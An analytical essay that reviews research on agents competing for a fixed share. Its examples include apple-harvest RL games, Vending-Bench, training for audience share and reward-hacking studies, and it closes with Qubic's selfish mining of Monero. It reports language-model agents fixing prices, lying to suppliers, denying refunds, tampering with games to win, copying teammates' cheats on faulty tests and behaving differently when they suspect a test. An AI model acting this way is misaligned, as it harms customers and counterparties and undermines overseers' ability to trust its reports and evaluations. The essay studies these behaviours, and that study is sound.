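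Perolat and colleagues then compared fixed groups of firing and non-firing agents. By episode 3,000, an agent earned more by firing regardless of how many others fired, so the stable outcome was for everyone to fire. The total harvest was largest with seven non-firing agents. Once there were more than five, each additional non-firing agent raised the firing agents' earnings and lowered those of the other non-firing agents.

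A large total harvest can hide a very unequal result. Suppose two agents share an orchard and can stun each other, and that one of them collects this many apples:

| | Other agent holds back | Other agent stuns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent stuns** | 9 | 1 |

The agent does better by stunning in both columns. The pair's total is also higher when only one stuns (9) than when neither does (6), so a designer who looked only at the total would prefer the outcome in which one agent gets everything. Perolat and colleagues measured equality separately from the total harvest because no single number adequately describes how such a group is doing.

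Agents can also keep an orchard alive without firing. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), groups of two to four self-interested learners kept their orchard healthy in all five training runs. Larger groups could strip theirs of apples, because each agent got the whole benefit of picking an apple but suffered only a fraction of the resulting harm.

### A fixed total and no reward

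None of these games has a fixed supply, because apples appear and disappear. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) built a world where the total stock of *biomass* never changes. An agent needs a certain amount to exist and must collect more before it can reproduce. Agents can attack everyone in the nine squares in front of them. When an agent dies, the biomass it was carrying falls to the ground, where its killer can eat it.

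These agents receive no reward. The first agents have random neural networks, and each child inherits its parent's network with small random changes, so behaviour spreads if it helps agents reproduce. Some runs had more than 60,000 agents.

Agents that could see their surroundings evolved to attack rarely, and about 75% of their attacks ended in a kill. Bejjani and colleagues take this as a sign of specialised predation. The pattern suggests that the agents chose when to attack, but it doesn't show whether they killed for the victim's biomass or to remove a competitor. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they crowded together.

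The result shows that selection alone can produce killing in a world with a fixed total, even if no one gives the agents the objective of maximising their share. However, the victim's biomass drops beside the killer, whereas a bitcoin owner's coins would not. In a survival game, language models also attacked one another for food, at rates above 80% under extreme scarcity (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*).

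### Changing the reward within one game

The best test of the effect of maximising a share would reward some agents for their own total and others for their share of everyone's total, in the same world with the same weapons. The closest experiments change the reward in other ways or use games without weapons.

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an early experiment, trained agents to play the video game Pong. A player lost a point for missing the ball, and the researchers varied the reward its opponent received. At +1 the game was zero-sum, and at −1 both players lost a point whenever either missed. Under the zero-sum reward, the agents hit the ball about 7 times per rally, and cutting the scorer's reward to 0.75 or 0.5 did not change this number. Rallies grew longer only when the agents had a strong incentive to keep the ball in play, so making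 a reward less competitive may achieve little if it still rewards winning.

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) compares objectives for language models trained on a negotiation game by playing against copies of themselves. Under the strictly competitive objective, where one player's gain was the other's loss, fewer games ended in a valid agreement. This fits the arithmetic, since two share maximisers who hold all the coins between them can never agree on a trade. With few successful games to learn from, the model learned to propose what the other player should receive when the rules asked for its own portion. This worked in some games against a copy but didn't carry over well to games with people.

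Other work compares private reward with a reward that includes other agents' results. *SocialJax* (2025) runs the same learning algorithm with individual and with common rewards in various games about public goods and shared resources. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), the same algorithm failed in different ways depending on whether an agent's reward counted only its own payoff or its partner's as well.

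*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) also used Gathering. A language model wrote one program for all ten agents to run, was instructed to maximise the average reward per agent, and revised the program three times. In some runs, it received only the average score after each attempt. In others, it also received measures of equality, peace and how long the apples lasted.

| Program | Apples per step, all ten agents |
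| --- | --- |
| Simple Q-learning | 0.77 |
| Walks to the nearest apple and never fires | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, score only | 3.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, score and social measures | 3.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, score only | 4.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, score and social measures | 4.59 |

The models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked when they were given the extra measures as well as the score. When they were given only the score, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. This is surprising, because an agent doesn't obviously raise the average reward by shooting a copy of itself. The wasted actions made little difference here, since the harvests were nearly equal. But the average reward gave the models no clear signal to remove the fighting. Telling them about its effects was enough to get it removed, even though the measures of those effects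 never counted towards the score.

### Competing without a weapon

When agents compete for a limited resource but can't attack, they tend to waste effort or push up prices. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies two foragers on a line, with a reward of 1 at the near end and a larger, undiscovered reward at the far end. Foragers in the same place split its reward. If the far reward is 5, the two get a total of 5 per step when both go there, but 6 when one stays at the near end. When each forager settles on the exploration rate that suits it best, often both explore or both stay. A forager can prevent many of these failures by sending the other a simple signal when it finds the far reward.

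Buying is closer to what the company's agent would do. In the market of Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition*, several agents acquire a limited resource such as shares, currency or computer time. The price rises with their combined demand:

lasting price = previous lasting price + α × demand

price paid = lasting price + β × demand

Here α sets the lasting effect of buying on the price and β the temporary effect. Each agent's score is the value it places on its purchases minus what it pays for them. Hossain and colleagues prove that the market has exactly one equilibrium, and give conditions under which agents that learn from observed prices will reach it. The buyers hurt one another only by bidding up the price, and each stops when another unit would cost more than it is worth to that buyer. The coin agent has no reason to stop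 while it has dollars to spend, because dollars add nothing to its score.

An AI system could also accumulate wealth simply by being a better supplier. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) analyse trade and employment among people and AI agents. They warn that a community could lose jobs and chances to grow if it hands all its work to cheaper outside AI agents.

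But agents without a weapon may still learn to deceive. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts with a team that has learned to share information and replaces one member with an agent that maximises only its own reward. If the rewards come from a finite pool, the researchers expect this agent to learn to send false messages.

### How far the games carry over

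The apple games have a built-in weapon that is very easy to find. An agent that picks among eight actions at random fires about 125 times in a 1,000-step episode, so it will soon hit somebody by accident. If an attack required ten particular actions in a row, random play would produce that sequence about once in a billion tries. Breaking into a wallet is more like the ten-action attack. The games are therefore good evidence about whether training keeps a harmful action that increases reward, but not about whether an agent would discover one. Current test worlds still include such a weapon. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), the players' instructions describe a "zap" that earns no points and does not affect the apples.

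The games probably also exaggerate the appeal of violence. A victim can shoot back when it returns, but no court can take the attacker's apples or permanently remove the attacker from the game. Perolat and colleagues point out that, unlike people who share a fishery, their agents can't bargain or appeal to local officials. In earlier laboratory games, human players could pay a fee to fine one another.

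These agents also don't plan. Leibo and colleagues' agents treat each other as part of the environment and don't reason about what the other is learning, so the researchers describe their model as covering only behaviour that arises by habit. An agent that reasons about its situation could refrain from an attack because it foresees the punishment, or find an attack that the game's designers didn't include. Gallego tested the second possibility by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat and letting its programs alter the simulation. The model found five ways to cheat, which raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measures of equality and peace. He found no tampering in the ordinary runs, where the models weren't asked to cheat.

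## Language-model agents told to make money or beat a rival

The agents in the apple games found their weapon by trying actions at random. A language model is trained on text about price-fixing, false invoices and stolen passwords before it gets a task, so it can come up with a harmful strategy whenever one might help. The open question is whether a goal such as making money leads it to use one.

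Researchers usually test language-model agents by giving an already trained model a goal and recording what it does. They don't train it further on the results, so any misconduct comes from the instructions and whatever the model learned earlier.

### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine to see whether they could stay coherent over a very long task. They often couldn't, and every model had runs that broke down after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Petersson also wanted to measure how well models acquire capital, because many hypothetical AI disasters require it.

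Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the test, gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year. The model finds wholesalers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds. According to the instructions, the company will judge the model "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

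In the Arena, a multi-player version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Andon Labs scores each model on its own balance. The coin agent has much the same objective if its share is measured against every coin issued, because it can then raise its share only by getting more money itself. A rival's loss helps it only if the rival's customers switch to it.

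The table combines scores from September 2026 with the conduct that Andon Labs and press reports describe. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could still see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made up the number.

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Recorded conduct, alone or in the Arena |
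| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for; did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Fixed prices; invented quotes; paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers; denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds; did not collude |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it; paid refunds |
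| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices; lied to suppliers and rivals |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; turned down cartels |

The models at the top and bottom of the table both behaved well, so misconduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. But the table doesn't show that lying was unprofitable for the models that lied, because the models also differ in how well they run a business.

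### Fixing prices and breaking the agreement

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in a simulation in early 2026. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, it persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so.

In an Arena game that July, GPT-5.6 Sol and its two rivals were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

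Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a week and always choose the cheapest, as they nearly always do in the Arena. If all three sellers keep the agreement, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and makes $65. If one charges $2.14, it sells all 300 at a profit of 64 cents and makes $192, while the others make nothing. The agreement harms customers, while breaking it harms the other sellers but saves customers a cent a bottle, or much more if it starts a price war.

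TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi and kept quiet about it for a week while both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices. Opus 5 also began acting as a wholesaler without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

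Price-fixing showed no steady trend as models improved. Opus 4.8, in May, fixed prices less often than the Claude models before it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, in June, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. In September, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Its opponents didn't collude either, which would have made a cartel harder to form but doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 rejected the idea each time it came up.

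The models' stated reasons for refusing to collude also changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) contrasts Opus 4.8 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused because it valued ethics and integrity more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 refused, it seemed to do so because of the possible consequences. In one run, it noted that rivals could report unfair behaviour, decided that the rules did not forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. A model that refrains only when it expects a penalty is a poor choice to manage bitcoins, since a thief can avoid a penalty by acting under a false name.

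Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that which acts the model refuses depends on how easily someone could detect them rather than how much harm they do. Alternatively, its training may have covered insurance fraud more thoroughly than quiet agreements between competitors.

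### Lying to suppliers and keeping refunds

Many of the recorded lies are ordinary bargaining tricks. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and claimed the lower figures came from several months of dealings with a distributor it had used for about three weeks.

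Claude World describes a case in which Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month and used no other supplier. It had been ordering from competitors, but the lie got it a 40% discount. The lie clearly raised the model's score compared with paying full price. It is harder to tell whether it beat the best honest alternative, such as spending the same effort on finding a cheaper supplier.

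Other misconduct came closer to theft. GPT-6 Sol kept goods a supplier had never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments as a matter of policy.

Refunds give the best measure of how much money cheating saved. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If both figures cover the same games, Opus 5 saved about $108 per game compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, a small sum for a business that can make thousands of dollars a year. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. The simulation gave it little reason to expect a penalty, since every message to management got the same automatic reply saying that somebody might or might not act on it.

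The weaker models earned less more because of poor judgement than because of honesty. Opus 4.8, in which Andon Labs found no deception, made less money than Opus 4.7, but it also sent roughly thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a worthless membership. A coin agent this gullible would probably suffer more thefts than it committed.

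### Training for a larger share of the audience

Unlike Vending-Bench, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trains the models and rewards them for their share of a fixed total. It does so on a small scale, with two open models, Qwen and Llama, of about eight billion parameters each. The model writes two sales pitches for the same product. Another model plays 20 customers with different personalities, who each read both pitches and choose one. Since the number of votes is fixed, one pitch can gain a vote only if the other loses it.

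The researchers then trained the model on the pitch the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They used the same procedure for election candidates' statements and social media posts about the news. Afterwards, the trained and untrained models competed on new material, and a third model checked their messages for false claims and other problems.

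The next table gives the results for the second version. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the comparisons against the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Gain in audience share | False claims before | False claims after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
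| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One sales pitch claimed that a case for a sports watch was silicone, which the product description never mentioned, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Training also increased populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Across all these measures, average misconduct rose in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

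Some of these increases look far larger in relative terms. El and Zou report a 189% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts, which amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the larger sales gain, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

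The experiment shows how rewarding models for their share can make them more dishonest, even when no one asks them to lie. Qwen and Llama already made occasional false claims, and whenever one appeared in a winning pitch, training made similar claims more likely. In the same way, a coin agent that sometimes exaggerated to its customers could learn to commit small frauds more often.

But misrepresentation and success did not always rise together. Under the first training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its share of customers barely changed, so the extra false claims seem to have won it almost no customers. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The customers were simulated, but El and Zou also showed Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

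The experiment doesn't test attacks on a rival, because a pitch could only persuade the audience. It also has no control group trained to please customers without competing for them, so the increase in false claims could come from training on persuasion in general. A model rewarded for each customer's satisfaction might learn to exaggerate just as much.

### Two agents and nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami put language models in a survival game where an agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and dies if it runs out. They didn't give the models a goal or tell them to survive. They did list the available actions, and wrote in one line that an agent could "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their energy.

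In the harshest version, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps. If it kills the other straight away, it lasts about 40. In half the conditions, the researchers added a sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Runs with an attack, standard prompt | Runs with an attack, "game" prompt |
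| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

So the attack rate above 80% belongs to a single model and a single prompt. The five models that never attacked were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku shared its energy in 83% of runs, which shortened its own life. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six runs for each combination, so GPT-4o's drop probably means five attacks became one. (The paper's text describes the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash the other way round from its table.)

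Masumori and Ikegami see the results as evidence of genuine survival instincts. That is a lot to conclude from so few runs, and an instinct shouldn't change much because of one sentence about a game. GPT-4o may have been continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested, in which two starving characters meet and the narrator mentions a weapon. However, the researchers saw similar behaviour when they described the attack more mildly, for example without the word "kill".

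The desperate setting mattered as well. In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o mostly shared and only occasionally attacked. The coin agent would normally be in this more comfortable position, since it doesn't die if it earns nothing for a week. But a company could create something like the harsh version by warning the agent that any business that loses money will be shut down. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of businesses run by AI agents. Many went bankrupt, and the researchers found that pressure to recover the losses could lead agents to choose different tools, including harmful ones such as dark-web services.

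### Cheating to win, and copying a cheat

Honest effort can be almost useless when a goal is far beyond an agent's ability. Researchers have told language models to beat a much stronger chess engine, while giving them access to the computer running the game. Some tampered with the game, for example by altering the stored position. They would almost certainly have lost by playing fairly, so even an unreliable cheat gave them a better chance of winning. The coin agent likewise cannot reach its goal through honest translation work.

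Training models to reason by reinforcement learning seems to make this kind of conduct more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that this training substantially raises the rate at which models exploit flaws in a task, and that giving them more time to reason raises it further. In most of its test environments, however, at least one model rarely exploited the flaws.

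Cheating can also spread from one agent to another, which would matter to a company that ran many copies of its coin agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on programming tasks with more than 20,000 agents. Each task included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

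GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated when working alone. When a single sentence in their instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. The coin agent's daily reward could have a similar effect. A program that counts coins without checking where they came from will count stolen ones too, and an agent that knew this might treat it as permission to steal.

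Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that was nearly always labelled as rejected. The record of the cheat had shown them working code for a test that every honest solution failed. A company that circulated a report on an agent's failed theft might similarly teach its other agents how to attempt one.

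Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning the number fell to 12, and after two it fell to 2.

Cheating could carry over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Cheating also did not carry over in networks of 256 agents, which saw their neighbours' code without any label. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

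These agents were teammates with no reason to hurt one another, so Vaid's results are little evidence of how agents would treat rivals. But they do show that a model's behaviour when tested alone can be a poor predictor of its behaviour in a group.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But the same model invented a price history for a vending-machine supplier. The programming task had an explicit rule and a simple way to report the problem, whereas haggling by email leaves more room for excuses. A model's good conduct in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest in another.

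### Bare instructions and suspected tests

Models in Vending-Bench are told that only their bank balance counts, which could encourage ruthlessness. The company in our example gives its agent an equally bare goal, so the test is realistic in this respect. Such a goal doesn't always lead to lying, since GPT-6 Astra received the same kind of instruction and never lied. Explicit rules don't reliably prevent misconduct, because El and Zou told their models to be truthful and Vaid told the agents not to cheat, yet misconduct still occurred in both studies.

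Harm to simulated people is harder to interpret. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model deceives suppliers only when it correctly identifies them as simulated, the test exaggerates the danger to real people. According to TechFeed, Petersson replies that nobody has shown that models can distinguish a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from real life. A model that mistook real customers for simulated ones could harm them.

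Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming environment with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, and from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. The research took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

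Fable 5.2 also recognised Vending-Bench. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, relays Andon Labs' report that the model remembered details from the paper about the test, such as how it calculates customers' demand. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable 5.2 suspected a trap, and it wondered whether its trading partners were real. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Even if this model did nothing harmful in the test, that would be weak evidence of how it would behave with money it believed to be real.

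A model's knowledge that it is being tested can thus push the results in either direction, and the error is hard to correct without knowing its size. Anthropic found in its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

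### Contests with real money

Live contests avoid some of these doubts. In late 2025, the lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over a fortnight. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the aim was to learn how models trade by default, under conditions that simulated trading can't fully reproduce. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

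| Model | Final balance |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. The title of Protos' article, *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, is a fair conclusion about the models of that time. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a similar test in live currency markets, where another Qwen model made the largest profit.

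These contests are weak evidence that models behave well when real money is at stake, because they measured returns rather than conduct. The models also had little opportunity to do harm. They competed in the rankings, but a trader with $10,000 can't noticeably move the price of bitcoin, and one model's loss added nothing to another's account. The models also had no suppliers to deceive or customers to ignore.

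Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test, gives models more freedom. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and a web browser. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

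All 15 businesses lost money in the 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but still came first, with an average loss of $89, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which is far more cautious than breaking into wallets. One of the 15 businesses sold translations, like the company in our example. It made one sale and lost $104. Three days is too short to judge whether any of these models would turn to fraud after months of losses, once it had run out of honest ways to make money.

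## What happened when real actors sought a larger share of a currency

In the summer of 2025, the mining pool Qubic tried to take over the mining of Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. It relied mainly on selfish mining, the strategy that simulated agents had learned from reward. Here, people chose the strategy and ran the campaign, and the miners they attacked could respond.

### A plan announced in advance

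Qubic is a blockchain project led by Sergey Ivancheglo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency IOTA. Its mining pool sold the Monero it mined for dollar-backed coins, used these to buy Qubic's own coin, QUBIC, and destroyed the QUBIC it bought. The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025) reports that the scheme attracted enough miners to raise the pool's share of Monero's computing power from under 2% in mid-May to over 27%. DL News' *Monero hashrate tug-of-war eases as Qubic loses 51% dominance* puts the July peak at about 45%. After a backlash from Monero's users, the share fell to around 10%.

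This part of the scheme deliberately reduced the total supply of QUBIC, which raised every remaining holder's share. Qubic paid for the coins it destroyed, so it robbed no one, and the miners who joined did so voluntarily. Dan Dadybayo, a researcher at a wallet company, estimated that Monero's miners together earned about $130,000 a day and that somebody could win over a majority of them by paying an extra $7,000 to $10,000 a day.

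Ivancheglo said he would seek 51% of the computing power between 2 and 31 August, as an "economic demo". He denied malicious intent, but warned that Qubic might reject other pools' blocks, as any majority pool can. DL News quotes the project as saying its end goal was for Qubic's miners to provide Monero's security, with the block rewards passing through Qubic's infrastructure.

That goal resembles maximising a share of a currency, although Monero's supply isn't capped. The network adds a block about every two minutes, and each new block creates 0.6 coins, with no end date. Qubic was therefore competing for about 430 new coins a day, and it couldn't take coins that people already owned through mining alone.

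### The disputed majority

On 12 August, Qubic (2025) announced in a press release that it had exceeded 51% of Monero's mining power. It said its pool had withheld blocks and published them at strategic moments, making other miners' work "worthless". Qubic called this a validation of economic theory rather than an attack. Kraken, a large exchange, stopped accepting Monero deposits as a precaution, because a majority pool can reverse payments.

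Qubic's supporters then paid one of the project's harshest critics to check the claim. Ivancheglo supplied the wallet information needed to prove which blocks' rewards had gone to Qubic. Deshe found in *The Qubic Minority Report* that the pool had created 250 of the 699 blocks on the main chain, or 35.8%, in the 24 hours to midday on 12 August. Deshe concluded that the pool had at least 28% of the computing power and that a majority was implausible.

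The lower figure allows for the possibility that selfish mining made the pool look bigger than it was. Under Eyal and Sirer's formula, an attacker needs about 28% of the mining power to get 35% of the blocks if it wins every tie, and about 34% if it loses every tie. Later measurements showed that Qubic was close to the second case, so its true share that day was probably nearer 35%.

Deshe also found that the difficulty of Monero's puzzle fluctuated more than usual from 16 July, more than two weeks before the announced start. When other miners' blocks drop off the chain, the software reacts as if computers had left the network, so the fluctuations suggest that Qubic was already testing the attack.

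### Finding the hidden blocks

Monero's ledger doesn't reveal who receives a block's reward, so to measure the campaign, researchers had to work out which blocks were Qubic's. They ran their own Monero nodes, the computers that keep and pass on the ledger, and recorded discarded blocks as well as accepted ones. They combined these records with data that Monero volunteers had collected from inside Qubic's network. Qubic's blocks also had a recognisable pattern in a field that miners can fill in freely. Qubic's lead developer later published "view keys", which let outsiders see payments to an address but not spend them, and these largely confirmed the identifications.

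Qubic created 22.4% of the blocks on the main chain over about eleven weeks. The researchers also counted discarded blocks and estimated that Qubic had 23.4% of the computing power on average. They found no sustained period in which it had a majority.

Outsiders could only sometimes tell when Qubic was withholding blocks, so the researchers looked for stretches of at least four hours in which the network discarded two or more blocks an hour, and joined stretches separated by short gaps. This gave ten periods totalling about 430 hours, during which Qubic's share of the power averaged 28.3%. The discarded blocks show roughly what each side lost in those periods:

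| | Found | Kept | Discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qubic | 4,345 | 3,239 | 1,106 |
| Everyone else | about 10,990 | 9,341 | about 1,650 |

Some of these blocks would have been lost to accidental forks anyway. A pool with 28.3% of the mining power can raise its share of the new coins by sacrificing its own blocks only if it destroys at least 2.5 of other miners' blocks for each one it loses. Qubic destroyed about 1.5 for each one it lost. Its share of the main chain in these periods was 25.7%, below the 28.3% it could have expected from honest mining.

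### A loss that continued for weeks

Qubic's blocks reached other nodes late, even when their timestamps were earlier than those of the competing blocks. As a result, γ, the share of honest mining power that built on Qubic's block in a tie, was close to zero. When γ is zero, selfish mining earns more than honest mining only for a pool with more than a third of the mining power. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that a selfish pool of Qubic's average size would get 24.6% of the blocks. Qubic got slightly more than that, but less than it would have got by mining honestly.

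The pool didn't follow a single strategy either. In several early periods, it published its branch when its lead fell to one block. In the longest period, which held well over half of the blocks in the table, it often published while still two blocks ahead, which avoided ties but gave up the chance to destroy more blocks later. In two of the ten periods, both with unusually high computing power, it got a larger share of the chain than honest mining would have brought.

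The easier puzzle might still have made the attack profitable later. Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so an attacker doesn't have to wait weeks to benefit, as it would on Bitcoin. The researchers recalculated how hard the puzzle would have been if the chain had grown at its normal speed, and estimated that the lower difficulty earned Qubic an extra 462 blocks in the intervals after the ten periods. Even with these, Qubic finished with 11,045 blocks, while honest mining should have earned it about 11,505. The missing 460 blocks were worth 276 coins, or between $65,000 and $95,000 at the prices of those weeks.

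The researchers tried 80 combinations of thresholds for defining the withholding periods, and Qubic earned less than its share of the mining power under every one.

A program trained to maximise its share of new Monero would have clearly gained from withholding in only two of ten periods. Training would probably have weakened the behaviour, or taught the program to withhold only when it had enough power. Qubic's managers had other reasons to continue. The campaign brought publicity, and the price of Qubic's coin (QUBIC) rose during the August announcement. Those gains may not have lasted, since QUBIC lost 43% of its value between 1 August and 17 October, while Monero lost 1%.

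Deshe argued that the raid was a useful stress test and that nobody should blame an attacker who gives notice, doesn't spend the same coins twice, and cheats "the system itself" rather than its users. The distinction between the system and its users is hard to maintain for selfish mining, because the discarded blocks belonged to other miners, who had paid for the electricity to produce them.

### How Monero's users fought back

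Volunteers connected computers to Qubic's network and recorded the mining jobs it gave out and the solutions that came back. They could sometimes match the two to rebuild a hidden block and broadcast it before Qubic wanted to. Qubic encrypted its messages, but at first so weakly that the volunteers recovered the key. It then repeatedly changed its keys and methods. Later it left the transactions out of the jobs it shared, so that outsiders could complete a block only after Qubic had published it. Nobody can show how much the volunteers' efforts harmed Qubic.

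The disruption affected ordinary users on 14 September, when the network replaced 18 consecutive blocks, about 36 minutes of its history. A user quoted by ForkLog said this invalidated a "massive amount of transactions". Monero normally makes recipients wait ten blocks before spending a payment, so the usual wait wouldn't have protected someone whose payment was in the first of the 18 blocks.

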